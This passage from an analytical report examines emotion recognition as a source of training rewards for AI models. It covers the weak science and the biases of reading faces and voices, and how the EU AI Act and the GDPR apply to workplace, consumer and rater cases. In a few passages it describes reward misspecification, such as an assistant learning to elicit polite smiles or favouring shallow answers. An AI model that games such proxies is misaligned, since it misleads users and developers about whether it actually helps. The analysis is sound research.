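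Speech, too, can fail to show what a person feels. Nikolic and colleagues cite studies of patients with damage to part of the right frontal lobe, who lose the spontaneous melody of emotional speech but still understand it in other people. A recogniser would probably classify such a patient as calm or bored. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) treats predicting people's own reports of their emotions from observers' labels as a research problem, which would be unnecessary if the two were interchangeable.

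Bodily signals are harder to fake, which makes them seem more objective, but someone still has to decide what a sensor's measurement of sweat or heartbeat means. When people are angry, the electrical conductance of their skin can rise, fall or stay the same, and it also rises during other emotions. Barrett and colleagues report that summaries of hundreds of experiments have found no set of bodily changes that reliably identifies an emotion. Patterns of brain activity that separate anger from fear in one study tend not to reappear in others.

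Sensors on the face have shown some promise, at least for detecting expressions. Nierula, Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Occlusion-Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition in VR*, fitted 20 volunteers with virtual-reality headsets that recorded facial muscle activity, while cameras filmed the lower half of the face. On a seven-category measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, the system scored 43% using muscle activity alone, 41% using video alone and 51% using both. The final test used only two people. The researchers labelled each trial with the emotion they had told the volunteer to take on before copying a photograph, so the system learned to detect the instruction, whether or not the volunteer felt the emotion.

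Text is different because people can state their reaction outright. When the woman in Case D writes that this is the third wrong answer in a row, the developer learns both that she is unhappy and why. Most messages are less direct, and readers disagree about them. Inoshita argues that some of this disagreement would remain no matter how many readers were asked, because the words support several interpretations. If so, a classifier's 95% confidence in "frustrated" is not evidence that it has identified what the writer meant. Inoshita accepts that such systems can detect real differences between large groups of messages, which is closer to what developers need for training.

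### Who gets misread

The 70% overlap between regions means that up to 30% of the associations between expressions and contexts differ. In the experiment with 45,231 reactions, many facial movements that represented similar experiences also differed in strength between Japan and the West. A recogniser tuned to one population could mistake a habitually restrained user for an indifferent one.

*Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople* found that Japanese participants showed every target emotion clearly when they copied photographs, but only happiness and surprise when researchers gave them scenarios instead. If developers collected only copied faces, their dataset would make emotions seem easier to recognize than they are.

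One remedy for cultural bias is to ask people in each culture what expressions mean to them. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 5,833 people in six countries imitated faces from photographs and rated the results in their own languages. Several of the researchers work for the emotion-technology company Hume AI. A network trained on the ratings can allow for local meanings and ignore physical appearance. This should reduce cultural bias in reading expressed emotion, but it doesn't verify what the people in the photographs felt.

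Racial bias can enter through the labels. Nazanin Andalibi, an information scientist, told Scientific American that some algorithms associate Black faces with negative emotions no matter how much the person smiles. Cowen and Prasad tested their own network for such differences and found that it performed consistently across the demographic groups in the test data. But if human raters judge some groups' faces more harshly, a network that reproduces their judgements will match the labels equally well for every group and pass the test.

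A more diverse group of labellers may not solve the problems raised by disability and neurotype, because the expressions themselves differ. *Mismatching Expressions* compared autistic and non-autistic people's faces and found differences in how much parts of the face moved and how smoothly. Autistic expressions could look more or less intense depending on the part of the face, so turning a recogniser's sensitivity up or down for autistic users would not correct the error. The researchers tracked points on the face rather than use emotion-detection software, partly because earlier work had criticised the software's accuracy.

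Face coverings can also make emotion recognition fail. In the headset experiment, a standard face-analysis program identified about 16% of expressions correctly, compared with about 14% expected from random guessing among seven categories. Facial paralysis might cause similar failures, though the experiment did not test it.

### From a scowl to a reward

Even perfect detection of an expression can produce mostly wrong conclusions about emotion, because anger is uncommon. Suppose that 10% of an assistant's replies make the user angry. Users scowl at 30% of those replies, a little above the 25% that Barrett gives for scowling in anger in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. They also scowl at 5% of the other replies, perhaps because they are concentrating. Out of 1,000 replies:

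| | Scowl | No scowl | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Not angry | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 75 | 925 | 1,000 |

Only 30 of the 75 scowls come from angry users. In symbols:

P(angry | scowl) = (0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.40

A scowl therefore means anger 40% of the time, and the system misses 70 of the 100 angry reactions. If only 2% of replies made people angry, the 40% would fall to 11%, even if the software and how often people scowl when angry or not angry stayed the same.

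A scowl is still useful for training, however, because it raises the probability of anger from 10% to 40%. If one answer to a question angers 20% of users and another angers 10%, users with the same scowling habits will scowl at the first 10% of the time and at the second 7.5% of the time. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 2.5, but the worse answer still gets more scowls. If users reported their anger accurately, a developer would need about 100 reactions to each answer to be fairly confident of the difference. With scowls, it would need about 1,000, which a company with millions of users can collect.

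Random noise thus weakens a signal, so a model needs more data to learn from it, but it doesn't necessarily push the model in a wrong direction. It can still reduce performance in practice. When Lian and colleagues rewarded their recogniser according to another model's judgement of which description fitted a video, its performance fell, and they suspect noise in those judgements was the cause.

Errors that depend on the answer are worse. Suppose a careful explanation of a tax rule angers only 5% of users, but a quarter of the rest scowl because it takes effort to follow. A shallow explanation angers 10%, and 5% of the rest scowl. The careful answer draws scowls from about 25% of users and the shallow one from 7.5%. Training on scowls would favour the shallow answer even though it angers more users, and more data would make the mistake more consistent. The man in Case A who frowns at the second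 step of his tax explanation may be giving this kind of misleading feedback.

Bias against a group works differently. Suppose most users scowl at 30% of the replies that anger them and 5% of those that don't, while one group scowls at 30% and 15%. If 10% of replies anger each group, this group scowls at 16.5% of replies and other users at 7.5%. If the group mostly asks about one subject, the model will learn that good answers on that subject are bad. A developer can remove the constant difference by comparing each user's reactions with that user's own average. But this group's scowls also respond less to real anger. A 10-point rise in the share of replies that anger them adds 1.5 points to their scowling, compared with 2.5 points for other users. Even after the correction, their anger would have only 60% of the normal influence on the model.

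### Does a useful reward need felt emotion?

A machine can't always tell what people feel. But a reward has to rise when answers improve and fall when they get worse, and a facial movement can do this without anyone knowing the feeling behind it. Cui and colleagues' taxi learned from faces without any emotion labels. Some psychologists also use face-reading software without claiming to identify feelings. *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* measured how expressions pass between people on a video call and explicitly said that it did not infer subjective emotional states.

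A developer who takes this position avoids much of the scientific dispute, but has to test whether the score predicts correct answers, finished tasks or considered ratings, and whether it does so equally well for autistic users, Japanese users and users with a disability. High agreement with emotion labels would not show this. Such a test could have caught the problem in the tax example, because the careful explanation was more correct even though it drew more scowls.

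Felt emotion does matter when the aim is to make someone feel better, as with an assistant for emotional support. The judo fighters smiled mainly when they were with other people, and users may likewise smile politely at an assistant with a friendly voice. An assistant rewarded for smiles could become good at prompting polite ones without making users feel better. To find out whether users felt better, the developer would have to ask them, though some people describe their own feelings badly.

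## Does the EU ban on emotion recognition reach training?

The ban reaches training in some settings. Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer therefore can't let an assistant learn from emotions it infers from staff's faces. Other rules apply to consumers at home. The Act is much less clear about a developer who runs an emotion recogniser only on stored recordings, or who pays people to react to an unreleased model.

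The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include the ban, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. One reason Recital 44 gives for the ban is the weak science behind emotion recognition. The other, in the text that the German data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, is the imbalance of power at work and in education, where such intrusive systems could lead to unfavourable treatment.

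The article applies once a system infers emotions in a covered setting, with no condition about accuracy or unfavourable treatment. A developer could still argue that neither reason for the ban fits training, because unreliable scores can improve a model if there are enough of them, and no manager has to see anyone's score. But a worker may still have to sit in front of the camera, whatever happens to the score afterwards.

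### The conditions of the ban

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explains it most fully. The Commission approved a draft in February 2025 and adopted the guidelines in July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), an Italian academic summary. The guidelines' examples are only indicative, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what the ban means, but national regulators rely on the guidelines. The German regulator's guidance page, the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, follows them closely.

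The ban covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service for the banned purpose, and using it. Placing on the market means making the system available in the EU for the first time as part of a business, whether or not customers pay and even if they can only access it online. Putting into service means supplying the system to a deployer for first use, or starting to use it oneself, for its intended purpose. The Act doesn't define "use", but the European Commission takes it to cover using the system at any time after it is on the market or in service, including when someone builds it into another service or process.

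An employer who infers staff emotions breaks the ban even if the provider's terms forbid it. The Commission accepts that the provider of a general-purpose system that can read emotions may not know where customers will use that feature. It expects the provider to prohibit banned uses in its terms where it can, and to act if it learns of one. The provider is more likely to learn of a banned use when the system runs on its own platform. A developer that collects reaction scores from an employer's staff can hardly claim not to know that the system is being used at work.

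The Commission interprets "emotions" broadly. Its examples of banned systems include ones that infer students' interest and attention, or employees' boredom, motivation and job satisfaction. But an exam system may track a student's gaze to detect forbidden material, because where someone is looking is not an emotion.

The Commission defines the workplace broadly enough to include recruitment and the probationary period, so a company can't use emotion recognition to choose its staff. In education, the ban depends largely on the institution's role. People may learn a language at home with an app that reads their emotions, but a school can't require its pupils to use the same app.

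The Commission interprets the medical and safety exception narrowly. It limits therapeutic uses to certified medical devices, and takes safety to mean protecting life and health, not preventing theft. The exception can cover a system that helps an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions, but not one that checks staff for stress, burnout or depression. An employer may measure anxiety or boredom only where it creates a specific danger, such as when staff work with hazardous machines or chemicals, and only as far as strictly necessary.

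An employer that relies on the exception may not use the data for any other purpose. The Commission gives judging a worker's performance as an example of a forbidden purpose, but the rule is broad enough to forbid training a general assistant on the data. Suppose a chemical plant records its operators' faces to detect dangerous levels of stress. The plant couldn't give the recordings to an AI developer for training, though they would be valuable because the reactions are real. It is less clear whether the detector's provider could use them to make the detector more accurate, since that might count as the same safety purpose.

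This restriction on data comes from the guidelines, not the article. The Future of Privacy Forum connects it to the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, which restricts the reuse of personal data for new purposes. A developer who persuaded a court to disregard the guidelines would therefore still be subject to data protection law.

### Disputes over scope

Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data, although the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system does. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026) points out that the Commission takes the ban to cover only systems that use biometric data, and that only the Court of Justice can confirm that reading. The Commission argues that the ban and the rules for permitted emotion recognition should cover similar systems. If the Commission is right, an employer could let an assistant learn from frustration in its staff's typed messages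 without breaching the ban. If a court read the article literally, Case B would be unlawful even with the cameras off.

The article also omits intentions, which the definition includes. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban seems narrower than the definition and may leave intentions out. The Commission and the Bundesnetzagentur include intentions in the ban. So does the Dutch data protection authority, which sought public comment on its interpretation in October 2024, according to EPIC's *Comments to Dutch DPA re Emotion Recognition* (2024).

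This could matter for training because a developer may care less about how employees feel than about whether they are about to give up and close the assistant. Predicting this from a face looks like inferring an intention. The Forum gives the similar example of detecting from employees' faces in meetings that they intend to resign. But a face that suggests someone is about to give up probably also suggests frustration, so the developer would gain little from the narrower reading.

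The Dutch authority interprets the covered settings as broadly as the Commission does, including working from home, online learning and recruitment. Werner (2025), in *Dutch Regulators Call for Clarity on AI Emotion Recognition Ban*, reports that respondents to the authority found "emotions", "intentions" and "physical states" poorly defined, and that it was unclear whether the ban covered systems that detect fatigue or stress in employees. The Commission's guidelines exclude fatigue from the ban because it is a physical state, but include general monitoring of stress at work.

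It is also unclear whether the ban covers systems that read emotions only as a secondary function. The Commission's closest example is cameras used to detect aggressive behaviour in a football stadium, which unavoidably film the security staff too. The Commission places such systems outside the ban because their primary objective is not to assess employees' emotions, but the deployer must make sure that the staff aren't disadvantaged as a result.

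This reasoning applies poorly to a developer that says its primary objective is a better assistant. The stadium cameras pick up staff by accident, while training on staff reactions depends on reading those particular people. The developer could also avoid reading them by leaving the camera off.

### Is labelling training data a "use"?

Suppose an employer records its staff's conversations with an assistant, and a month later the developer runs an emotion recogniser over the recordings on its own servers. The scores don't affect any live conversation and are used only as rewards for training the assistant's next version. The developer has two arguments that the ban doesn't apply, and the Commission hasn't directly addressed either.

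The recogniser is probably in service, even though the developer has never sold it or supplied it to anyone. This matters because, on the Commission's interpretation, "use" begins only once a system is on the market or in service. Putting into service includes a developer's own use. The Commission's example is a public authority that builds a fraud-scoring system in-house and then deploys it. A recogniser that scores recordings week after week is likewise doing the job its developer built it to do, although this is an inference from an example about fraud scoring, not emotion recognition.

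The developer's better argument relies on Article 2(8), which exempts development before release. Labelling is part of developing the next assistant, which is still unreleased.

The developer is working with two systems, the next assistant, which is unfinished, and the emotion recogniser, which is complete and running. If the exclusion for the assistant also covered every tool that helps to build it, an employer could run emotion recognition on its staff and escape the ban by sending the scores to a training team. A court could prevent this by considering the recogniser separately.

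The ban probably leaves some room to run an emotion recogniser on a worker before release, because a team has to try it on someone's face to find out whether it works. The Commission accepts that developers may experiment with techniques that could break another of the Act's bans in a consumer product, such as manipulative techniques. A sensible dividing line is whether the recogniser is itself being tested or is being used to improve something else. No official source draws this line, but it fits the Commission's view that the Act applies to each system once it is on the market or in service.

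Analysing the recordings outside the office probably makes no difference to whether the ban applies. The article could be read as being about where the system runs, but Recital 44 refers to detecting people's emotional state "in situations related to the workplace and education". This describes the situation the person was in, which for a frown at work is still the workplace, even if software analyses it elsewhere.

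Article 2(8) offers even less protection once a product is released. The handlers in Case B use a released assistant during ordinary work, with the recogniser already running. The Commission expects a system to comply throughout its life. It also says the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, meaning temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulation. Its example is a town that recruits volunteers to try out facial recognition in the streets during carnival. The exclusion doesn't apply even though the volunteers agreed to take part, so the town must comply fully with the Act or use one of the Act's special procedures for testing.

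A separate exclusion in Article 2(6) covers systems developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. An academic experiment like the one with the simulated taxi would have a good claim to it. A company improving a commercial assistant would not, because product-oriented research fails the "sole purpose" requirement, according to *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025). The same paper argues that the exclusion doesn't extend to publishing a system, so a university team that put its recogniser online for anyone to download could lose the exclusion. The boundary is hard to predict, particularly in partnerships with companies. Interoperable Europe, an EU website, reports that stakeholders have asked for more guidance on the research exclusions, especially for pre-clinical research and medical products.

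Even if the labelling breaks the ban, the resulting assistant is not necessarily a banned system. The article covers systems that infer emotions, and an assistant trained using people's facial expressions may not infer anything from faces itself. A system like LUSTER is different because it predicts the user's emotion before every reply. If it worked from voices instead of text, an employer couldn't use it on staff, even if the developer had trained it lawfully.

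### Does a reward without a label infer emotions?

A developer might try to avoid the ban by removing emotion labels. The system would take video of a claims handler's face and output only a number, such as 0.7, for use as a reward.

The Commission distinguishes counting smiles from concluding that someone is happy. The number 0.7 does not fit neatly into either category, because it neither describes the face nor names a feeling. As with a reward for smiles, its classification depends on why the developer prefers an answer that scores 0.7 to one that scores 0.2. If the developer prefers it because the handler probably liked it more, the number is an estimate of satisfaction.

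The Commission does not accept the label "angry attitude" as a way round the rules, which suggests that the name of the output shouldn't matter. Its account of inference also doesn't require the result to be a word. But none of its examples involves a reward without an emotion label, so the view that the rules cover such a reward is an interpretation.

The conclusion is stronger for some training methods than for others. Face valuing, for instance, predicted from a user's face when they were about to press the disapproval button. Disapproval is close to an angry attitude, and being about to press a button is close to an intention. A developer who used this method on staff would struggle to argue that the ban didn't apply.

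The developer has a better case with the taxi experiment, because its network learned to detect events in the game, such as a crash, rather than facts about the person watching. The developer could compare the network to the exam system that tracks students' gaze.

But the comparison is imperfect, because a student's gaze shows where the student is looking regardless of what the student feels, while a face reveals a crash mainly because the person cares about it. Cui and colleagues tied participants' pay to the taxi's earnings to make sure they cared. The network therefore seems to rely on emotion to reach its answer. A court could still disagree, since no part of the network has to correspond to an emotion.

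Most assistants would not be in the taxi's position, because their developers want to know whether users liked an answer. An exception would be a developer who trained a network to predict from users' faces whether an answer was factually correct. That reward would be more useful than one based on smiles, and more likely to fall outside the ban.

The reading behaviour that Chang and colleagues collected includes both kinds of information. Whether a person looked at the last paragraph is not an emotion, but which of two answers they preferred is close to satisfaction. The legal status of brain signals is also uncertain. The Commission lists recordings of the brain's electrical activity among behavioural biometrics, so the error signals used to train the robot arm would probably meet the biometric condition. Noticing an error is hardly an emotion in the everyday sense, but neither is attention,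 which the Commission includes among emotions.

### Consumers, staff and paid raters

The ban doesn't cover Case A while the man is at home doing his own tax return. The Commission comes close to saying this itself, since it places emotion recognition of customers outside the ban and mentions virtual voice assistants as an example. The system is still high-risk, and the Act's separate bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people could also apply.

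But consumers don't always use consumer products at home. If a school required its pupils to use the assistant, the ban would apply. A freelance accountant who asked it the same tax questions for a client might also be in a workplace, since the Commission's definition includes self-employed people. Applying the ban there would do little to protect anyone from an employer, so a court might be reluctant to do it. However, the developer can't reliably tell from a camera whether someone is working, so it would be prudent to switch off emotional-data collection for business and school accounts.

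Case B is the clearest breach. The Commission's examples of banned systems include call-centre webcams that track employees' anger and workplace digital assistants that measure their boredom. The developer supplies the recogniser and uses its output. The insurer is a deployer even though it never sees a score, because the Act's definition depends on who has authority over the system, and the insurer decided to have its staff use this one. Consent from the handlers would not help either company, because the article has no exception for consent.

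One passage in the guidelines appears more permissive. The Commission allows a call centre to use emotion recognition on employees for "personal training purposes" if nobody responsible for HR sees the results and they have no effect on the working relationship. This means training the employee, not a model, but a developer could argue by analogy that model training should also be allowed because its scores never reach a manager either. The analogy is weak because employees benefit from practising staying calm with angry customers, but may get nothing from having their frowns used to improve a product. A court might also reject even the use the Commission allows, because the article makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons.

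The raters in Case C are probably in a workplace. This is an inference, because none of the Commission's examples mentions people who rate AI models, but its definition of a workplace is broad enough that a different answer is unlikely. A developer who used emotion recognition to pick expressive applicants for the rating job would have an even weaker case, because the Commission specifically includes recruitment.

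Case C therefore depends mainly on whether the exclusion for development applies. The developer's position is strongest if the recogniser is itself experimental, the raters sit in a studio, and the scores are used only to test whether the method works. It is weakest if a finished recogniser scores raters every day over a video link from their homes, because that recogniser is arguably in service and a home is more like real-world conditions than a studio is.

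Raters may need as much protection as claims handlers, even though the developer pays them to react. Comparing their work to an employee's personal training would be reasonable if their scores affected neither their pay nor their future work, but developers have a motive to use the scores in those decisions. The most expressive museum visitors produced the most useful signal, so a developer could save money by inviting back only the raters whose faces are easiest to read. People with impassive faces would then lose work because of emotion recognition, as would autistic raters whose expressions the software misreads. Recital 44 describes this kind of unfavourable treatment.

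The ban can therefore make it harder for a developer to record twenty of its own engineers trying an early version than to record thousands of consenting customers. Engineers may find it hard to refuse their employer, even though they probably understand the technology better, while a customer can close the app. Using unpaid helpers instead may not avoid the ban, because the Commission includes volunteers in its definition of a workplace. It is unclear whether that definition also covers someone who takes part in a single one-hour study, since their connection to the organisation is much looser than a regular volunteer's. A developer can avoid the question by asking raters to press a button when they dislike an answer, because no software then has to infer how they feel.

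Other rules may protect raters further. The Act lets member states keep or introduce laws on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, and collective agreements can also go further than the ban. The Commission notes that a directive on working conditions in platform work applies from December 2026, so a developer who recruits raters through an online labour platform will have to check that directive too.

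## What does the EU AI Act require of the emotion recognition it permits?

In Case A, the EU AI Act permits the software that reads the man's frown at home, but classes it as high-risk. From 2 December 2027, its provider will have to test it, document it and put it through a formal assessment before release. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses an emotion recogniser professionally has had to tell people that it is running.

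Annex III of the Act is a closed list of high-risk uses in eight areas, such as employment, policing and biometrics. Point 1(c) covers AI systems intended for emotion recognition. Because the classification depends on the intended use, a developer can't avoid it by having a person check the scores. The European Commission regards human oversight as one of the duties that come with the high-risk classification.

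### The Commission's examples

The European Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026. The example closest to Case A is still the video-game system that reads players' reactions. That system is high-risk even though nobody makes a decision about any player and the emotions matter only as evidence about the product.

In the call-centre example, software estimates customers' satisfaction from the tone, pitch and volume of their voices. One of the listed purposes is purely statistical, so a system can be high-risk even if its estimates do not affect the caller.

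A third example is a smart watch that monitors its wearer's mood from signals such as voice and heart rate, and suggests ways to feel better. The European Commission considers it irrelevant whether only the wearer sees the results. So if a developer ran the recogniser on each user's phone and collected only the scores, that would be better for privacy but probably wouldn't change the classification.

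The Commission is more tentative about AI companions that use voice or video calls, because their classification depends on whether the provider intends them to infer emotions. If a provider used such inferences as training rewards, that would be good evidence that it intends this.

All these examples are provisional. The consultation was due to close on 23 June, but the Commission extended it by a month and planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy. The Commission does not appear to have adopted them by early December. It seems unlikely to change its position on the game or the call centre, because its July guidelines on transparency already rely on the draft's examples and account of emotion recognition.

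### Can a provider opt out?

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past human decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, documents the decision and registers the system in an EU database. Regulators can overrule the provider's decision.

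The European Commission understands preparatory tasks as work such as indexing or searching files before someone assesses a case. An emotion score is itself the assessment, so the developer in Case A probably couldn't rely on the argument that scoring faces only prepares for training. The Commission also says that giving data a score or ranking is likely to go beyond a narrow procedural task.

A system that met one of the four conditions would still be high-risk if it profiled people. Profiling has three elements: automated processing, personal data, and the aim of evaluating personal aspects of someone, such as their preferences, interests or behaviour. An emotion recogniser always involves the first two, because it is software that uses biometric data, which the Act defines as personal data.

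The third element is slightly open to argument, because the developer could say that it is evaluating its own answers, not the man who reads them. But it evaluates them by working out whether he liked them, which is a judgement about his preferences. Inferring an emotion from his face also involves prediction, assessment and judgement. Profiling involves at least one of these, which is why the Commission accepts that simply sorting people by age or height need not be profiling.

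The Commission's documents conflict on whether the exemption is ever available. The May draft says that permitted emotion recognition is high-risk insofar as Article 6(3) doesn't apply, which leaves room for exemptions. The European Commission's July *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that all emotion recognition systems are high-risk unless the Act prohibits them. In practice the July version is almost certainly right, because it is hard to imagine a system that infers someone's emotions without evaluating that person. A separate tool that only cuts recordings into clips might qualify for the exemption. Splitting the recogniser into small modules wouldn't exempt it, because the Commission assesses components that work together towards a high-risk purpose as one system.

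### What the provider has to do

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) lists the technical requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act: risk management, data governance, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Lawmakers wrote these requirements mainly for products that affect individuals directly, and some fit a training tool awkwardly.

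*Data quality.* The provider must use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Photographs of actors posing would be a poor choice for Case A, which involves the spontaneous expressions of people puzzling over a tax form. It is less clear what counts as an error. If observers label a face as angry but the person reports having been deep in thought, the Act gives no rule for deciding which label is correct.

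The provider must also look for bias and correct it. To find out whether the recogniser misreads autistic users, the provider needs to know which users are autistic, which data protection law treats as sensitive health data. Article 4a, in the European Union's July amendment, allows providers to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't work. They can't pass the data to anyone else, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. Article 4a would not allow the developer to use this data to make the assistant more pleasing.

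*Risk management.* The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them. In Case A, misreading one frown does the man little harm. The larger risk is that training on thousands of misread frowns from one group makes the assistant serve that group worse. Because the recogniser is intended for use in training, a careful provider would include this risk, although no official example does.

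*Accuracy.* The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't set a figure or specify whether the provider should compare the recogniser's output with observers' labels or with people's own reports. A provider could therefore present a good benchmark score that is weak evidence of how well the system recognises what users felt. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 15 adds a duty to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. An assistant that learns from reactions to its own answers is exposed to this problem because its answers affect the data it learns from.

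*Documentation and logging.* The technical file must let regulators judge whether the system complies, and the system must automatically log events while it operates. For a training tool, useful logs would show which version of the recogniser scored which recordings, and which training run used the scores. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for the technical file, but not for the logs.

*Human oversight.* The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. Nobody can review millions of reaction scores one by one, so a workable arrangement might give an engineer the authority to inspect samples, discard a suspect batch and halt a training run before the new model reaches users.

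Before release, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets these requirements. Providers carry out the assessment themselves for most uses in Annex III. For biometric systems, including emotion recognisers, they can do so only if they have applied harmonised standards (official European technical specifications) or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise an independent organisation, called a notified body, must carry out the assessment. The July amendment gives emotion recognition its own code in the list of systems that notified bodies can apply to assess.

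If the developer built the assistant on its own general-purpose model, as the large AI companies do, the AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises the assistant. The AI Office would also be responsible for any independent assessment before release, and would delegate the work to a notified body.

### An attempt at self-certification

Autischer and colleagues tried to certify the emotion recogniser from RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam reads a viewer's face and the film changes according to the emotion detected. Nobody maintained the original software anymore, so the researchers rebuilt it and assessed it with a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation.

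The rebuilt recogniser chose between anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right 54% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. But its average confidence in its answers was only about 27%, so it was giving the four emotions nearly equal probabilities. The researchers also measured its entropy, which is highest when every option has the same probability. It was 1.38, and the maximum for four options is ln 4, or about 1.39. The original documentation reported only accuracy, so its readers would not have noticed this.

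If a developer used the recogniser's probabilities to compute training rewards, the rewards would be almost the same for every face, even though the most likely label was right more than half the time.

The researchers then built a larger network, added a third collection of faces and simulated poor lighting, head coverings and blur. Accuracy rose to 68%, though on a different mix of images, and average confidence rose to 79%. Autischer and colleagues count the higher confidence as an improvement in reliability, but it may now be too high, because it exceeds accuracy by 11 percentage points.

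The original datasets had no information on race, age or gender, so the researchers used software to estimate these characteristics from the photographs and test for fairness. Accuracy was nearly 70% for white faces, 67% for Asian faces and 62% for Black faces, a gap the researchers judged acceptable. For people over 70 it was only 46%. They left this uncorrected, partly because they couldn't find more training images and partly because older people were not the installation's main audience, a justification that would not hold for a tax assistant.

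The improved recogniser passed, but the researchers tested it on only two of the catalogue's six dimensions, reliability and fairness. They didn't have time to test the others that carried similar risk. They also assessed their own work, and the pass mark for accuracy was 60%. They say the result does not establish legal compliance, because the catalogue isn't a harmonised standard and the European standards bodies had not finished the standards that would count. The exercise is most useful as evidence that testing a recogniser reveals faults that can't be found in its paperwork.

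### Telling people that the recogniser is running

Article 50(3) requires deployers to inform everyone exposed to an emotion recognition system that it is operating, with an exception for lawful police use. The man in Case A isn't a deployer, because he uses the assistant privately. The developer is both provider and deployer, because it decides whether to run the recogniser and how to use the scores.

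The notice must be clear and accessible, and must come no later than the person's first exposure to the system. The European Commission's example is a pop-up before a computer game starts, telling players that the game records their faces and captures their emotions. The duty covers everyone exposed, including children, so if the man's daughter leans into view, the notice he dismissed last month does not satisfy the duty to inform her.

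The AI Act requires the deployer to say that the recogniser is operating, but not why. A notice in Case A could therefore satisfy Article 50(3) without mentioning training. The developer would still have to disclose training as a purpose under data protection law, and the Commission suggests combining the two notices.

Informing people about emotion recognition does not make it lawful. The July guidelines state this explicitly and give workplace emotion recognition as an example of a use that can remain prohibited despite a notice. An employer therefore can't make Case B lawful by showing a pop-up.

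### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Until then, a developer can run Case A without a conformity assessment, though data protection law, the Act's bans and the duty to inform apply.

Even after the new date, a high-risk system that was lawfully released before it will be exempt from the duties until the provider significantly changes the system's design. This suits a product that stays the same for years, but an assistant that learns from its users changes with every training run. Neither the amendment nor the draft guidelines explain whether retraining is a significant change. Producing new parameters with the same process might not be, but adding a recogniser to an assistant that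 had none almost certainly would be. The rule gives developers a reason to release early and to keep an old recogniser when a better one is available.

As worded, the exemption for older systems covers the whole Regulation apart from the bans, so it could also be read as removing the duty to inform people. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of questions and answers, contradicts that reading, stating that the only grace period within Article 50 concerns the marking of AI-generated content. A developer who relied on the literal wording and didn't tell people about a recogniser would be taking a considerable risk just to avoid showing a brief notice.

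### A recogniser built only for training

Suppose the developer in Case A takes the recogniser out of the product and runs it only on stored recordings. The man still talks to the assistant on camera, but no customer uses the recogniser.

As under the ban, in-house use probably counts as putting the recogniser into service. In its July guidelines, the European Commission treats a company that uses its own chatbot in-house as a provider, which supports this reading. The recogniser would then need a conformity assessment even though nobody outside the company will see it.

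The exclusion for development before release is as uncertain here as it is for the ban. If it does not apply, the developer in Case A can still continue by complying with the high-risk duties, whereas an employer who is wrong about the ban has to stop.

Article 60 also allows providers to test high-risk systems, including unfinished emotion recognisers, on consumers in real-world conditions before release, if a regulator approves the plan and participants give informed consent. The tests can normally last no more than six months, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. That is easy while the scores are only stored in a file but difficult once they have changed a model's parameters, so a developer would be wise to keep test scores out of any model it intends to release.

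The developer must also inform people if it analyses recordings of them later, because Article 50(3) covers recordings as well as live use. It should tell users before it starts recording. If it already holds video calls from people who received no such notice, it would have to contact them before running the recogniser.

Like the ban, point 1(c) applies to the finished assistant only if the assistant itself infers emotions from faces or voices. A company that bought an assistant without that ability would have no emotion recognition duties under the Act and might never learn how the developer had trained it.

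## Does European data protection law allow training on emotional data?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows training on emotional data in some circumstances, but the developer needs a legal basis for every use of the data. For consumers' faces and voices, that basis will usually have to be consent. The GDPR applies alongside the EU AI Act, so a developer can comply with the Act and still break the GDPR.

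The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answers the Irish authority's questions about training AI models on personal data. The opinion doesn't discuss emotion recognition, so applying its tests to facial expressions and voices takes some interpretation.

### Are emotional data personal data?

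Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A video of the man in Case A is personal data, and so is a score of −0.6 stored next to his account number. The EDPB points out that information can relate to a person even when only a machine can read it. A row of numbers computed from his face is therefore personal data, even if no engineer could recognise him in it.

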